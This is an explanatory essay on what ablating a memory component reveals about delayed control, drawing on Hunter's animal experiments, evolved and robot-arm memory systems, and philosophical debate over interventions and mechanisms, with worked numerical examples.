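# Removing a Memory Component to Test Delayed Control: What Interventions Show About Cognitive Mechanisms

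## The delay test and the claims it is used to support

In delayed control, a cue guides behaviour after it is no longer available to the senses. Psychologists study this with delayed response tasks, in which the experimenter shows an animal a cue, takes it away for a set time, and then offers a choice that depends on what the cue was. Roboticists also use these tasks with machines. To find out which part of the animal or machine retains information about the cue during the delay, researchers in both fields often disable the part they suspect, called the candidate component, and run the task again. Removing or disabling this component is called an ablation.

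### A robot at a junction

In what roboticists call the road sign problem, a small wheeled robot starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze and drives up a corridor. It passes a lamp, which is on the left in some trials and on the right in others, in random order. The corridor ends in a junction where the robot's sensors can no longer detect the lamp, and the robot must turn towards the side the lamp was on. Ziemke and Thieme (2002), in *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, simulated this task with a Khepera, a miniature research robot with eight infrared sensors for nearby walls, two light sensors and two independently driven wheels.

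Suppose the robot turns the correct way nearly every time, even though the lamp can no longer affect it directly at the junction. If the robot and its surroundings were in the same state at that moment after a left lamp as after a right lamp, the robot would turn left equally often in both cases and be correct on about half the trials. So something in the robot or its surroundings must differ according to where the lamp was, and it must have carried the cue. This argument requires the lamp to be truly out of range and the order of sides to be random, since otherwise a habit such as alternating left and right could produce the same score.

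The argument does not identify what carries the information about the past cue. The carrier could be activity that keeps circulating in the robot's control network, or a lasting change in the strengths of the network's connections. It could also lie outside the network, in the robot's position in the corridor or the direction it faces. In external memory, the body's position or the surroundings hold information about a past cue, and there is no internal store.

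An observer can easily guess wrong about how a robot passes a delay test. Ziemke and Thieme gave their robot's network a switch unit that, when active, replaced all the network's connection strengths so that the robot would respond differently to the same wall. They evolved the network's settings by random variation and selection over 1,000 generations, scoring each candidate by how many maze runs, up to 20, it completed before its first failure. The successful network they analysed for the basic maze never used the switch. When the lamp had been on the left, the robot followed the left wall round to the goal. When the lamp had been on the right, it drove on until it faced the far wall of the junction and turned right there. It did both with one fixed set of responses to its current sensor readings.

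Since the responses were the same in both cases, the readings at the junction must have differed. This suggests that the robot's place or heading carried the memory, as in other robots that use their position as memory. An engineer who mistook the switch for the robot's memory and disabled it would have seen no change in the robot's behavior in this maze.

### Hunter's delayed-reaction experiments

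The task is much older than the robot. Walter Hunter, an American psychologist, began working on it as a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, after his teacher Harvey Carr proposed it. *The delayed reaction in animals and children* (Hunter, 1913) describes his tests of rats, dogs, raccoons and children.

An animal waited in a glass-sided chamber facing three food boxes, all equally far away. It had already learned to go to whichever box was lit. Hunter switched the light off before releasing the animal, so it had to choose the box that had last been lit. He rewarded correct choices with food and punished wrong ones. Guessing would succeed one time in three. He lengthened the delay between light and release step by step until the animal could no longer choose correctly.

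| Subjects | Longest delay | What they did during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rats | 10 seconds | Kept the body pointed at the box |
| Dogs | 5 minutes | Kept the body pointed at the box |
| Raccoons | 25 seconds | Mostly kept the body pointed at the box, but sometimes chose correctly after turning away |
| Children | 25 minutes | Could turn away, move about and still choose correctly |

The length of delay that an animal can bridge is a poor guide to whether it has an internal store. The memoir *Walter Samuel Hunter* (Graham, 1958) describes the rat as succeeding by "following his nose". It pointed itself at the lit box, held the pose in the dark, and ran straight ahead when the door opened. If it lost the pose for a moment, it might enter any of the three boxes. The rat's posture carried the information through the delay, much as the robot's place in the corridor did. The dogs also relied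 on posture, yet they bridged delays twelve times as long as the raccoons did.

Some raccoons and all the children, however, could go to the correct box even after losing their orientation completely, and loud noises during the wait did not disrupt the raccoons. Hunter called whatever made this possible a "symbolic process". According to Graham, Hunter later found the same ability in his infant daughter, whom he tested between her thirteenth and sixteenth months, before language could have helped her much.

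These results count as delayed control only if the cue had really gone. The lamp might have kept glowing faintly, or the experimenter might have given the answer away by shifting his position or changing his breathing. The lamp might also have warmed its box, making it smell more strongly. Hunter's controls for heat and for heat-driven smell were weak, and smell is a serious worry with raccoons. The psychologist L. W. Cole criticised the odour controls in print. In *A Reply to Professor Cole*, Hunter protested that Cole had quoted half a sentence and misrepresented him, which may be true but doesn't supply the missing control. If the raccoons that turned away were finding the box by smell, they had a cue at the moment of choice and needed no memory of the light. The raccoon result is therefore the least secure of the set, though it is the most interesting for anyone looking for an internal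 carrier in an animal without language.

### The four conditions

Hunter varied the delay and observed the animals' behavior, but he did not remove any component. To find out whether a particular component carries the cue, an experimenter has to change it from outside, which is called an intervention, and observe the effect. The basic test varies both the candidate component (intact or removed) and the delay (present or absent), which makes four conditions.

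Studies of intact animals had already used trials without a delay. *Comparative behavior of primates*, a later study of 24 zoo animals from a lemur to an orang-utan, used delays from zero to more than 180 seconds. In a robot trial without a delay, the lamp stays visible until the robot reaches the junction.

If the candidate component carries the cue, the scores should come out like this:

| | Lamp still visible at the junction | Lamp gone before the junction |
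|---|---|---|
| Component intact | High | High |
| Component removed | High | Near chance |

A robot that has lost the component should still turn correctly as long as it can see the lamp, but should do no better than chance when it can't. In this pattern, called a selective deficit, performance falls on trials that require keeping the cue in memory but not on comparable trials. Carlyle Jacobsen looked for it in the 1930s in monkeys without the front part of the frontal lobes.

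The inference needs all four conditions. Suppose the experimenter only compares intact and damaged robots on delay trials, and the damaged ones fail. They may have failed because the operation also cut the wires to a light sensor or weakened a motor. Trials without a delay need the same sensor and motor, so if the damaged robots score high on those, both explanations are unlikely. The intact robots also have to do both kinds of trial, because if they can barely manage the delay, a low score after the removal means very little. A short calculation on the four scores is needed to work out how large the extra loss on delay trials is and what can be inferred from it.

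An operation could produce all four scores in the table without affecting any memory store. Hunter's rats kept the cue in their posture during the delay. Suppose an operation only made such a rat restless. With the light still on, the rat would run to the lit box as well as before. With a ten-second delay, it would fidget, lose its posture and guess. This is an off-target effect, a change in behaviour caused by what an intervention does to parts other than the candidate component, and it would appear only on the delay trials. An experimenter would miss it from the scores alone but might catch it by also watching the animals during the delay, as Hunter did.

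### Five claims

Suppose that the test comes out as predicted and that nothing of this sort has gone wrong. Researchers have used results like this to support quite different conclusions, from the modest to the very ambitious:

1. The component affects the behaviour.
2. The component carries the cue across the delay.
3. The component's state represents the cue.
4. The animal or robot remembers the cue.
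5. There is something it is like for the animal or robot to remember it.

Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not.

A component affects the behaviour if the behaviour changes when an experimenter intervenes on that component and nothing else. This criterion is easy to meet. For example, disconnecting one wheel stops the robot from turning properly, so the wheel affects the behaviour even though it does not store the memory of a lamp.

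The claim that a component carries the cue is more specific. If removing the component makes the robot fail only on delay trials, that is evidence for the claim, since removing a wheel would spoil the trials without a delay too. But removing some parts could have the same selective effect even though they hold no information about left or right. For example, if a power supply feeds only the memory circuit, removing it makes the robot fail on exactly the delay trials, although the supply is in the same state whichever side the lamp was on. To show that a component carries the cue, an experimenter needs to find that its state during the delay differs after left and right lamps, and that this difference determines which way the robot turns. The most direct way is to leave the component in place, change its state from "left" to "right" in the middle of the delay, and see whether the robot now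 turns right.

A representation is an internal state that stands for something, guides behaviour because it stands for that thing, and can be wrong. Something can carry a cue without meeting that description, and Ziemke and Thieme thought their own robot was an example. In their hardest maze, the robot passed two lamps before the first of two junctions, and had to turn towards the side of the first lamp and then away from the side of the second. It managed this by changing its connection strengths once per run. In three of the four lamp arrangements, a wall ahead of the robot, rather than a lamp, directly triggered the change, at a moment that depended on how the lamps had steered the robot earlier. The new strengths would take the robot to the goal, and they were the same in three arrangements, two with the first lamp on the left and one with both lamps on the right. Ziemke and Thieme were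 willing to call this short-term memory, but denied that it represented the lamps in the traditional sense, in which an internal state corresponds to an external thing, because it related more to the coming behaviour than to the past stimulus.

Hunter had a looser view of representation, and wrote in his reply to Cole that mental content need not copy a stimulus to represent it. He thought the raccoons and one of the children probably carried the light as a kinaesthetic sensation, a feeling of movement or position that had become associated with the light and that they could revive when it was time to choose. It seems right that a state of the muscles could stand for a light, as a word does, but this doesn't help to distinguish such a state from one that merely prepares a movement. One way to distinguish them in the robot would be to change the rule after the lamp has gone, so that the robot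 must turn away from the lamp's side. A state that stands for "lamp on the left" would still be useful if the rest of the system can use it flexibly, while a state that only prepares a left turn would send the robot the wrong way.

Remembering is a property of the whole animal or machine, so evidence about one component can't by itself establish whether the animal or machine remembers. Hunter credited a symbolic process to a child who wandered off, came back and picked the right box, but not to a rat that picked the right box while holding its pose. He took this distinction further in later work. Graham describes a maze in which the animal kept returning to the same choice point and had to turn right, right, left, left, with nothing there to indicate which turn was due. Rats learned this with difficulty if at all, while children and what Graham calls higher animals could learn it. This evidence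 concerns how widely and flexibly the whole animal can use its past. How much flexibility remembering requires depends partly on what "remembering" means.

The claim about experience needs separate support. Hunter also published a theory of consciousness in the 1920s, after he had become a behaviourist. Graham reports that Hunter equated consciousness with a relation between a sensory process and a response in language, and held that a conscious effect always involves a verbal response to one's own verbal responses. By that standard, a raccoon could turn away from the light, come back, and choose correctly by an internal symbolic process without any conscious memory. Many people will find the standard much too narrow, since it rules out every animal without language by definition. But anyone who rejects it has to say what else would count as a sign of experience, and why removing a component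 and scoring turns at a junction would reveal it.

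## What removing a part can and cannot prove

Real operations rarely change only one component. To reach a deep part of the brain, for example, a surgeon cuts through the tissue above it. Defining an operation that changes only its target helps us judge how much a real one can prove.

### Woodward's conditions on an intervention

In 2003, the philosopher James Woodward set out conditions for a clean intervention as part of a theory of causation. In his theory, a cause is something that could in principle be used to control its effect. Roughly, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while the other relevant factors stay fixed. The definition doesn't require a human agent, so a falling rock that knocked out the component could count as an intervention.

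An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* shows why the conditions have to be strict. Low air pressure moves a barometer's needle and also brings on storms, so the needle predicts storms without causing them. If someone sets the needle at random, it no longer predicts storms. But if they set it to match the air pressure, it still predicts storms, and a careless observer could conclude that it causes them.

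Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), quote Woodward's four conditions. For the junction robot, with the component as X and the turn as Y, they amount to this:

1. The operation changes the component.
2. The operation alone settles the component's state, so that the lamp and the rest of the network no longer influence it.
3. The operation affects the turn only through the component.
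4. The operation does not tend to coincide with any other cause of the turn that bypasses the component.

A technician who loosens a connector without pulling it out breaks the second condition, because the component still sometimes responds to the lamp. The third condition is the hardest to meet. In the encyclopedia's example, patients who take a useless drug recover faster because they expect it to work, so giving the drug affects their recovery through their expectations rather than through the drug's own action. Opening up a robot or an animal can also have side effects, so experimenters usually include a sham operation, in which they do everything except remove the part. The fourth condition fails if the technician operates only on the robots whose wheels are most worn, and choosing the robots at random prevents this.

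These conditions define causation in causal terms, which looks circular, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that they don't presuppose the particular causal claim under test. An experimenter needs to know beforehand how removing the component affects the wheels and sensors, but not whether the component affects the turn.

The theory also defines "cause" broadly. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death, since watering would have changed the outcome. By the same reasoning, a memory circuit's power supply is a cause of correct turns after a delay, although it doesn't carry the cue. Even a clean removal therefore doesn't show that a component carries the cue.

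### Calculating the selective loss

On this approach, the effect of X on Y is the difference between the values Y takes under two interventions on X, against a stated background. For a robot that sometimes errs, Y can be its average score. The background matters because the delay test compares the effect of the same removal when the lamp is visible at the junction and when it is gone. Suppose the robot gets the following invented scores.

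| | Lamp still visible | Lamp gone |
|---|---|---|
| Component intact | 95% | 90% |
| Component removed | 93% | 50% |

Removing the component costs 2 points when the robot can see the lamp and 40 points when it can't. The selective loss is the difference between those two effects:

(90 − 50) − (95 − 93) = 38 points.

On delay trials, the robot is now only guessing.

The precision of the 38-point estimate depends partly on the number of trials. With 100 independent trials in each condition, the standard error is about 7 points, and the true loss is probably between 25 and 51 points. With 20 trials in each, the range is about 9 to 67. Even thousands of trials with one robot would give a precise estimate only for that robot.

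Percentage points are also a somewhat arbitrary unit. Suppose that damage lowers a score from 99% to 95% without a delay, and from 80% to 70% with one. The delay trials lost more points (10 against 4), but their odds of a correct turn fell by a factor of less than 2, compared with about 5 without the delay. When two reasonable scales give opposite answers like this, the evidence for a selective deficit is weak. The junction robot's deficit is clearly selective on both scales, since its odds fell from 19 to about 13 without a delay and from 9 to 1 with it.

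### When the delayed trials are simply harder

A large selective loss can still mislead if the delay trials are harder than the others for reasons unrelated to the component. Suppose the lamp produces a signal of strength 10 in the robot's network, and the signal fades to 5 by the end of the delay. The robot needs a strength of at least 4 to steer and guesses below that. The intact robot succeeds on both kinds of trial, except for occasional failures when a wheel slips.

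Now suppose the operation leaves the memory intact but smears grease on the light sensor, cutting every signal by 40%. With the lamp visible, the robot has a signal of 6 and steers as well as before. After a delay, it has a signal of 3 and guesses. The scores could look just like those in the table even though the memory still works, because the trials without a delay are easy enough for the robot to pass with a damaged sensor.

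A control task of equal difficulty addresses this problem. The experimenter keeps the lamp in view all the way to the junction but dims it until the intact robot scores 90%, the same as on delay trials. In the example, that means a signal of about 5. The greasy sensor also cuts this signal to 3, so the robot fails both tasks and the deficit no longer looks selective. If a robot scores 87% with the dim lamp and 50% after a delay, a weak sensor signal is unlikely to explain the difference.

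Equal scores don't guarantee that two tasks are equally sensitive to every kind of damage, though. An operation that slows the robot also lengthens the delay, so the cue has more time to fade before the robot reaches the junction. The dim-lamp task wouldn't reveal this, but timing the robot would, as would making an intact robot drive at the slower speed. A good control task has to match the delay task in whatever the operation might plausibly have damaged, and more than one control task may be needed.

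### Double dissociation

The experimenter can also address the worry about difficulty by looking for a second removal with the opposite effect. Suppose the robot also has an amplifier for faint light, and the experimenter removes the amplifier from a second robot.

| | Dim lamp, always visible | Bright lamp, then a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90% | 90% |
| Candidate component removed | 87% | 50% |
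| Amplifier removed | 52% | 88% |

This pattern is a double dissociation, in which one removal impairs the first task and largely spares the second, while another removal does the reverse. It rules out the explanation that both tasks draw on a single resource and one just needs more of it. If that were true, the robot without the candidate component would need to have less of the resource than the robot without the amplifier, because it does worse after a delay, but also more of it, because it does better with the dim lamp, which is a contradiction.

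A double dissociation, in which one removal impairs only the first task and another impairs only the second, doesn't prove that the robot contains a separate module for each task, though many researchers would like to draw that stronger conclusion. Suppose a network has ten units, numbered 1 to 10, and each contributes its own number to the signal on delay trials and 11 minus its number on dim-lamp trials, so that unit 1 contributes 1 and 10. Both signals add up to 55 in the intact network, and the robot needs at least 40 to steer. Removing units 8, 9 and 10 leaves 28 on delay trials, which is too little, and 49 on dim-lamp trials, which is enough. Removing units 1, 2 and 3 instead leaves 49 on delay trials and 28 on dim-lamp trials. The result is a double dissociation, even though every unit contributes to both tasks and the network isn't divided into modules.

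Someone who relies on double dissociations can reply that, even here, the method shows that the high-numbered units matter more for bridging a delay and rules out a single common resource. That is enough for most purposes in the study of delayed control, since a component can carry a cue and also do other work.

More removals could also settle whether the network has modules. Of the 120 ways to remove three of the graded network's ten units, 50 spoil only the delay task, 50 spoil only the dim-lamp task, and 20 spoil both. If the network instead had two modules of five units, with each unit adding 11 to its own module's task, no set of three would spoil both. The removals that spoil both tasks therefore distinguish the graded network from the modular one, and an experimenter who publishes only the cleanest pair of cases omits that evidence.

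### Storage, support or general damage

Even with good controls, a selective loss fits more than one hypothesis about what the component does. We can use Bayes' rule to work out how far the result favours each one. For each hypothesis, we multiply its prior probability by the probability of the result if that hypothesis is true, then divide by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses.

Suppose one of three things is true: the component stores the cue, it only supports storage somewhere else (as a power supply would), or removing it does general damage. The numbers here are again invented.

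| Hypothesis | Probability before | Probability of a selective loss | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores the cue | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
| Supports storage elsewhere | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| General damage | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.545, and dividing each by that gives the last column (which sums to slightly more than 1 because of rounding). General damage was a serious possibility before the experiment and is now a remote one. But storage was 1.3 times as likely as support before the experiment and is only 1.5 times as likely after it. Repeating the operation on more robots of the same design would hardly help separate the two, since robots without a power supply will fail the same trials every time.

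General damage is nearly ruled out because the table gives it only a 0.05 probability of producing a selective loss, and a number that low requires a well-matched control task. If the delay trials are much harder than the others, that probability might be 0.4. The final probabilities would then be about 0.49, 0.32 and 0.18, and we would have learned little from the experiment.

The experimenter can separate storage from support with a result that is much more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Recording the intact component during the delay could provide one. Suppose the probability of finding different states after left and right lamps is 0.9 if the component stores the cue and 0.2 under either of the other hypotheses. If the experimenter finds such a difference, the probability of storage rises to about 0.86 and that of support drops to 0.13.

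### Changing the part and engaging the behaviour

Philosophers have argued at length about why removing a part and recording its activity complement each other. In 2007, the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver proposed that the two kinds of experiment together establish that a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour. His criterion, mutual manipulability, requires that the part be inside the system, that some change to the part's activity change the behaviour, and that some change to the behaviour change the part's activity.

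The standard example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when tapped on the head. An experimenter can destroy one of the touch-sensitive neurons in its head and see whether the worm still backs up, drive that neuron with an electric current and see whether the worm backs up without a tap, or tap the head and see whether the neuron fires.

To show that a part belongs to a mechanism, it is not enough to show only that doing the task changes the part, or only that changing the part affects the task. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, quote Craver's example of blood flow in the brain, which rises when a person does a mental task. Someone who only recorded the rise might think it was part of the mechanism. Craver excluded it on the grounds that preventing the rise would not stop the person from doing the task.

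Baumgartner and Gebharter objected that the second requirement is impossible to meet if "change" means an intervention in Woodward's sense. A behaviour cannot change unless some part of the system behaves differently. Most philosophers in this debate also deny that the behaviour causes what its own parts do, because a whole overlaps its parts and causes must be distinct from their effects. So whatever changes the behaviour must also change some part by a route that bypasses the behaviour, which Woodward's third condition forbids. For example, touching a mimosa plant makes certain cells release potassium ions and lose pressure, which folds the leaves. The touch changes the plant's movement and the state of its cells together, so it is not a clean intervention on the movement with respect to the cells.

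An intervention is "fat-handed" if it reaches its effect by two or more routes. Taken strictly, Craver's criterion would then imply that no part belongs to any mechanism. Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that relaxing Woodward's conditions doesn't fully solve the problem, since the part and the whole might vary together only because the experimenter keeps disturbing both.

They then used the defect as a test. If experimenters search hard for a way to change the behaviour without affecting any of the suspected parts, and never find one, the best explanation is that the behaviour consists of what those parts do. This conclusion is always provisional, because someone might still find such a way. *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (Romero, 2015) also uses fat-handed interventions to explain how wholes and parts are related without either causing the other.

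Baumgartner and Gebharter's objection is a good one, but it doesn't apply to removal. They dispute the claim that an experimenter can intervene on the whole and watch the part. Removing a component changes a part to see what happens to the whole, and they accept that clean interventions in that direction may well exist.

Craver, Glennan and Povich gave up that claim in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021). They now describe a behaviour as a process that begins with an input and ends with an output, so intervening on it doesn't require a whole to act on its own parts. To start the worm's reversal, an experimenter delivers the tap, an ordinary earlier cause of the neuron's activity. In the junction robot, the experimenter would switch on the left or right lamp, record the component's activity in the corridor, and note which way the robot turns.

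One argument is that fat-handedness is a problem only when an intervention changes two things that could each have produced the effect independently, and a behaviour and its parts are not alternative causes in that sense.

The revised criterion combines three experiments: preventing the part's activity, stimulating it, and recording it while the behaviour runs. The activity must be the same in all three. Suppose a tap makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and an experimenter then makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron with a steady 80 pulses a second. These are different activities, even though a report could call both "activation", so the second experiment doesn't show what the bursts do. Similarly, forcing a unit in a robot to ten times its normal level may turn the robot left even if the unit's normal activity never would. If all the results fit, Craver and colleagues conclude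 that the part lies causally between input and output.

Baumgartner and Casini constructed a case that meets all these conditions even though the part never carries any influence from input to output. Their case is abstract, but a robot with an unreliable battery illustrates it. Suppose the robot is meant to turn after seeing a lamp, and a second unit always responds to the lamp.

| Battery | Does the lamp change the component? | Does the component affect the turn? | Experiment that succeeds |
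|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No, it is always on | Yes, together with the second unit | Removal |
| Half full | No | Yes, by itself | Stimulation |
| Low | Yes | No, only the second unit does | Recording |

An experimenter who did the removal on a full battery, the stimulation on a half-full one and the recording on a low one would get three positive results, even though there is no battery level at which the lamp changes the component and the component then changes the turn. The example is artificial, but researchers could make the same mistake when they combine recordings from one group of animals with removals in another group that was trained differently.

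To block the route through the second unit, the experimenter keeps the background constant and holds that unit in the state it would have without the lamp. The experimenter then switches the lamp on and checks whether the robot still turns. If it does, the lamp is affecting the robot through the component or another open route.

Philosophers also disagree about what the 2021 reply conceded. *Rethinking interlevel experiments* (2026) argues that experiments on the action potential, the electrical pulse of a nerve cell, establish only causal mediation, in which an earlier event affects a later one through something in between. On this view, nothing remains of the special relation between whole and part that Craver set out to analyse. Baumgartner and Casini largely agree, and defend a different theory of that relation. This may be a loss for Craver, but causal mediation is what a researcher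 needs to establish to learn which part carries a cue from the lamp to the turn.

A claim that a part stores the memory needs a more specific recording than the general criterion requires. A circuit that boosts the memory might switch on after a lamp on either side, and it would then meet the criterion without distinguishing left from right.

### Necessity, sufficiency and putting the part back

Removal tests whether a part is necessary, and stimulation tests whether its activity is sufficient. A part may be necessary for the behaviour in this robot, at this delay and with its present wiring, but unnecessary in a robot that has learned to park against the left wall after a left lamp. A part's activity is sufficient only when the rest of the system is working, so stimulating the worm's neuron won't make the worm back up if it has no muscles.

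Craver and colleagues use a bicycle to show that a part can be necessary for a process even though acting on that part cannot drive the process. The bottom bracket is the fitting in the frame that holds the spindle between the pedals. It is necessary because pedalling does not move the bicycle without it. But nothing you do to the bracket will drive the bicycle along a flat road, whereas turning the spindle will. The bracket is a standing condition, a stable structure that the process needs but does not alter.

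They still count the bracket as part of the mechanism. Baumgartner and Casini object that pedalling doesn't affect the bracket, so the bracket can't be a causal step between pedalling and moving. They add that if standing conditions count, gravity and moderate temperatures would seem to count too. A part that only supports storage, such as the power supply, may well resemble the bracket, whoever is right about the word "mechanism".

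In a restoration test, the experimenter puts the part back and sees whether the behaviour returns. Suppose the junction robot's score on delay trials rises from 50% to 89% once the component is back. That rules out permanent harm to neighbouring parts, and makes it unlikely that the robot had worn out between the first tests and the later ones. If the score fell again when the part was removed a second time, that would strengthen the case.

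Restoration does not rule out side effects that last only as long as the part is missing. If unplugging the component leaves a loose wire that feeds noise into the steering, plugging it back in will also stop the noise. An engineer can check for this by plugging in a dummy that outputs a constant, harmless value. Restoration also does very little to separate storage from support, because replacing a power supply brings the memory back too. The component's state when it returns matters more for that distinction than the fact that it returns. If an engineer reinstalls the component in the "left" state and the robot turns left without having seen a lamp, this is evidence that the state is sufficient to produce the turn, which is the kind of evidence a claim about storage needs.

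### When removal changes nothing

If removing a component leaves the scores unchanged, that is usually weak evidence that the component was idle, because another part may have taken over its work. Craver and colleagues give the example of the kidneys, either of which can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own. If a surgeon removes one of two working kidneys, the other compensates, and blood tests may show no change unless the system is under strain.

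Another calculation with invented numbers shows how much doubt can remain. Suppose the probability is 0.4 that a component is the robot's only store for the cue, 0.2 that it is one of two stores that can each do the whole job, and 0.4 that it is idle. Suppose also that removing it would leave the scores unchanged with probability 0.05, 0.9 and 0.95 respectively. If the scores do stay unchanged, the probabilities of the three hypotheses become about 0.03, 0.31 and 0.66. The component is then very unlikely to be the only store, but there is still about a one in three chance that it stores the cue.

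Baumgartner and Casini object that the 2021 criterion gives no grounds for ruling out any part, because nothing follows if a part fails one of the experiments. Under Craver's older criterion, a part is irrelevant if changing it doesn't affect the behaviour and engaging the behaviour doesn't affect the part. If only one of these conditions holds, the older criterion doesn't settle whether the part is relevant. A kidney is one such case, since its activity changes with the state of the blood even when its removal makes no difference.

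A researcher who suspects a backup can make the task harder, or remove several parts together and estimate each one's contribution with a rule from game theory such as the Shapley value. Recording the part's activity is often the quickest check. The switch unit in Ziemke and Thieme's robot can reasonably be called idle in the basic maze, where the successful network never used it, but that conclusion doesn't extend to their harder maze.

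## Robots with and without memory

A removal test is easiest to try on a robot that was deliberately given a memory, because its designers know in advance what the memory holds and when the robot uses it. In *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a memory, SimpleARM, for a simulated robot arm. They tested it on RoboMME, a set of 16 simulated tasks in which the arm needs information that its camera no longer shows. The arm may have to pick up the container that hides a red cube, choose the block featured in an earlier demonstration, repeat a movement a set number of times, or retrace a route.

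### Notes for a robot arm

Two trained networks control the arm. The first takes the instruction and the current camera image and proposes the next step, such as picking up the object at a particular point. The second turns that step into movements. Because the first network receives no earlier images, it has to guess which of several identical containers hides the red cube.

SimpleARM is a separate layer that stores notes for these networks. It can record which object is where, how many times an event has happened, and the order of the points along a route. Before the arm moves, a language model reads the instruction and proposes what to track. After that, only vision tools and fixed rules update the notes. For example, if two containers swap places, the tools follow them and keep each cube's note attached to the right container. SimpleARM erases its notes after each attempt at a task (an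 episode).

A note affects the arm only if SimpleARM reads it, which happens only when the proposed step has a gap that the note can fill. When the first network proposes to lift the container covering the red cube, SimpleARM looks up which container that is, finds it in the current image and corrects the target point. Zhang and colleagues traced one episode in which the network chose the wrong container twice and SimpleARM corrected the error both times.

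With SimpleARM, the arm succeeded in 67.2% of 2,400 episodes. The best earlier system succeeded in 44.5%, and a controller without memory in 32.7%. These systems differ in more than their memory, so Zhang and colleagues also removed one kind of note at a time from SimpleARM. For each removal, they ran 50 episodes of every task and compared the success rate with the intact system's on the same episodes. The table gives the change in percentage points.

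| Notes removed | Tasks that use them | Change on those tasks | Change where SimpleARM keeps the notes but never reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Two route-tracing tasks | −68.0 | −0.7 |
| Progress count | One counting task | −62.0 | 0.0 |
| Which container hides which cube | Two hidden-cube tasks | −53.0 | +2.0 |
| Which object a demonstration picked out | Three tasks | −44.7 | 0.0 |

The 68-point figure is the average of a 90-point loss on one route task and a 46-point loss on the other. Across all its runs, the intact system scored about 93% and 53% on these tasks, so these losses wiped out nearly all of its success on both. The second task is hard for the arm. Even a controller given the correct next step every time succeeded in only 55.6% of episodes.

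### Why unread notes make a good control

SimpleARM often keeps notes it doesn't need. In the counting task, it formed the same kind of notes as in the hidden-cube tasks in 77% of episodes, though no step required them. Removing these notes takes away the same kind of information as in the hidden-cube tasks, along with the vision tools' work to maintain it. If the removal had some other harmful effect, such as breaking shared code, it would probably lower the counting score too. A task in which SimpleARM never forms the notes is a weaker control because there is almost nothing to remove.

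Another experiment suggests that the unread notes were usable. Zhang and colleagues replaced the fixed rule for reading notes with a vision-language model that decided at every step whether to consult them. In the counting task, readings of the object notes rose from none to 29 per episode, and success fell by 38 points. In the episodes that got worse, the arm used a remembered position when it should have used the current image. The notes could therefore steer the arm, and removing them had been harmless only because nothing read them.

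Animal experiments rarely have a control this good. It would require a task in which the brain area still stores the cue but the animal never uses that memory.

Side effects can still look like memory loss if they affect memory tasks more than other tasks. In another variation, Zhang and colleagues made the system recompute the target point for every step, including button presses. This left all the notes in place but delayed a button press that had to come before the arm reached for a hidden cube. Scores on the two hidden-cube tasks fell by 20 and 22 points, while the average over all 16 tasks fell by only 2. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the change had damaged the memory for hidden objects.

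Scores on individual tasks also vary considerably by chance. After the route notes were removed, the score on one hidden-cube task fell by 16 points, even though SimpleARM never makes route notes in that task. Each removal used only one random seed. When Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of the system that should behave identically, 11.9% of individual episodes came out differently, though the average barely changed. This is a reason to distrust a single change of 10 or 15 points on 50 episodes, but not a change of 90 points.

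The arm and its surroundings were simulated throughout, and Zhang and colleagues suggest testing physical robots next. A real camera and gripper might well produce more incorrect notes.

### Stores and supports in the same system

Zhang and colleagues also removed two vision tools that only help keep the notes accurate. One recognises an object by its appearance, and the other checks its motion. Each score below comes from 200 episodes.

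| | Tasks that read the notes | Tasks that keep the notes but never read them |
|---|---|---|
| Tools intact | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Tools removed | 24.5% | 78.5% |

The selective loss is (73.5 − 24.5) − (77.0 − 78.5) = 50.5 points, close to the effect of removing the hidden-cube notes. The tools support storage, as a power supply supports a memory circuit. We couldn't tell this from the scores alone, but the designers published how the system works.

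The counting task offers better evidence about storage, because the count can be wrong. When the instruction asked for two or three repetitions, the arm succeeded in 82 of the 88 episodes with an exact count and in none of the 17 with a count that was too low. This pattern would be expected if the arm relies on the count. However, Zhang and colleagues didn't set the count themselves, so an awkward view of the scene might have caused both the miscounts and some of the failures. Changing the count during an episode, or erasing a single note, would be a more direct test than removing every note of one kind.

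A task that seems to require memory may not need much of it, so a high score alone could easily be mistaken for evidence of memory. In one hidden-cube task, the arm watches a video before it acts and must then find the right container. The controller without memory scored 88.7%. Removing the notes SimpleARM had made from the video lowered its score by only about 8 points, compared with 48 in a version where the containers swapped places. These scores don't show how the arm finds the cube without notes, but they suggest that it gets the cue some other way.

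### Simulated prey

In *Thinking Adaptive*, Gershenson, González and Negrete switched off the short-term memory of a simulated prey animal. The prey perceives only a half-circle in front of it. Once it turns to run from a predator, the predator is out of view, so it needs delayed control to keep running.

The intact prey has two memories that can bridge this gap. One keeps a list of things the prey has recently perceived and subtracts a fixed amount, normally 0.1, from the strength of each absent item at every time step. The other, part of the action-selection system, carries a fraction of each signal over to the next step. At the normal decay of 0.25, an unrenewed signal keeps three quarters of its strength at each step, so about a third is left after four steps. Gershenson and colleagues set both decay parameters to 1, which makes a signal vanish almost at once.

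They first tested learning. An intact prey searching for water came across a red spot and then a predator. It ran away, and it learned to associate the spot with the predator after this single encounter. A prey with both memories off also ran away, but it didn't form the association, presumably because the signal from the spot had vanished too soon.

Gershenson and colleagues then placed two copies of the trained prey near an area with two hungry predators. Both turned back at the red spot, before the predators could perceive them. The prey without memory went past the spot and into the area. When one predator chased it, it fled, but then it perceived the second and ran back the other way. The predators soon caught it. Gershenson and colleagues write that "he forgot that he was being chased".

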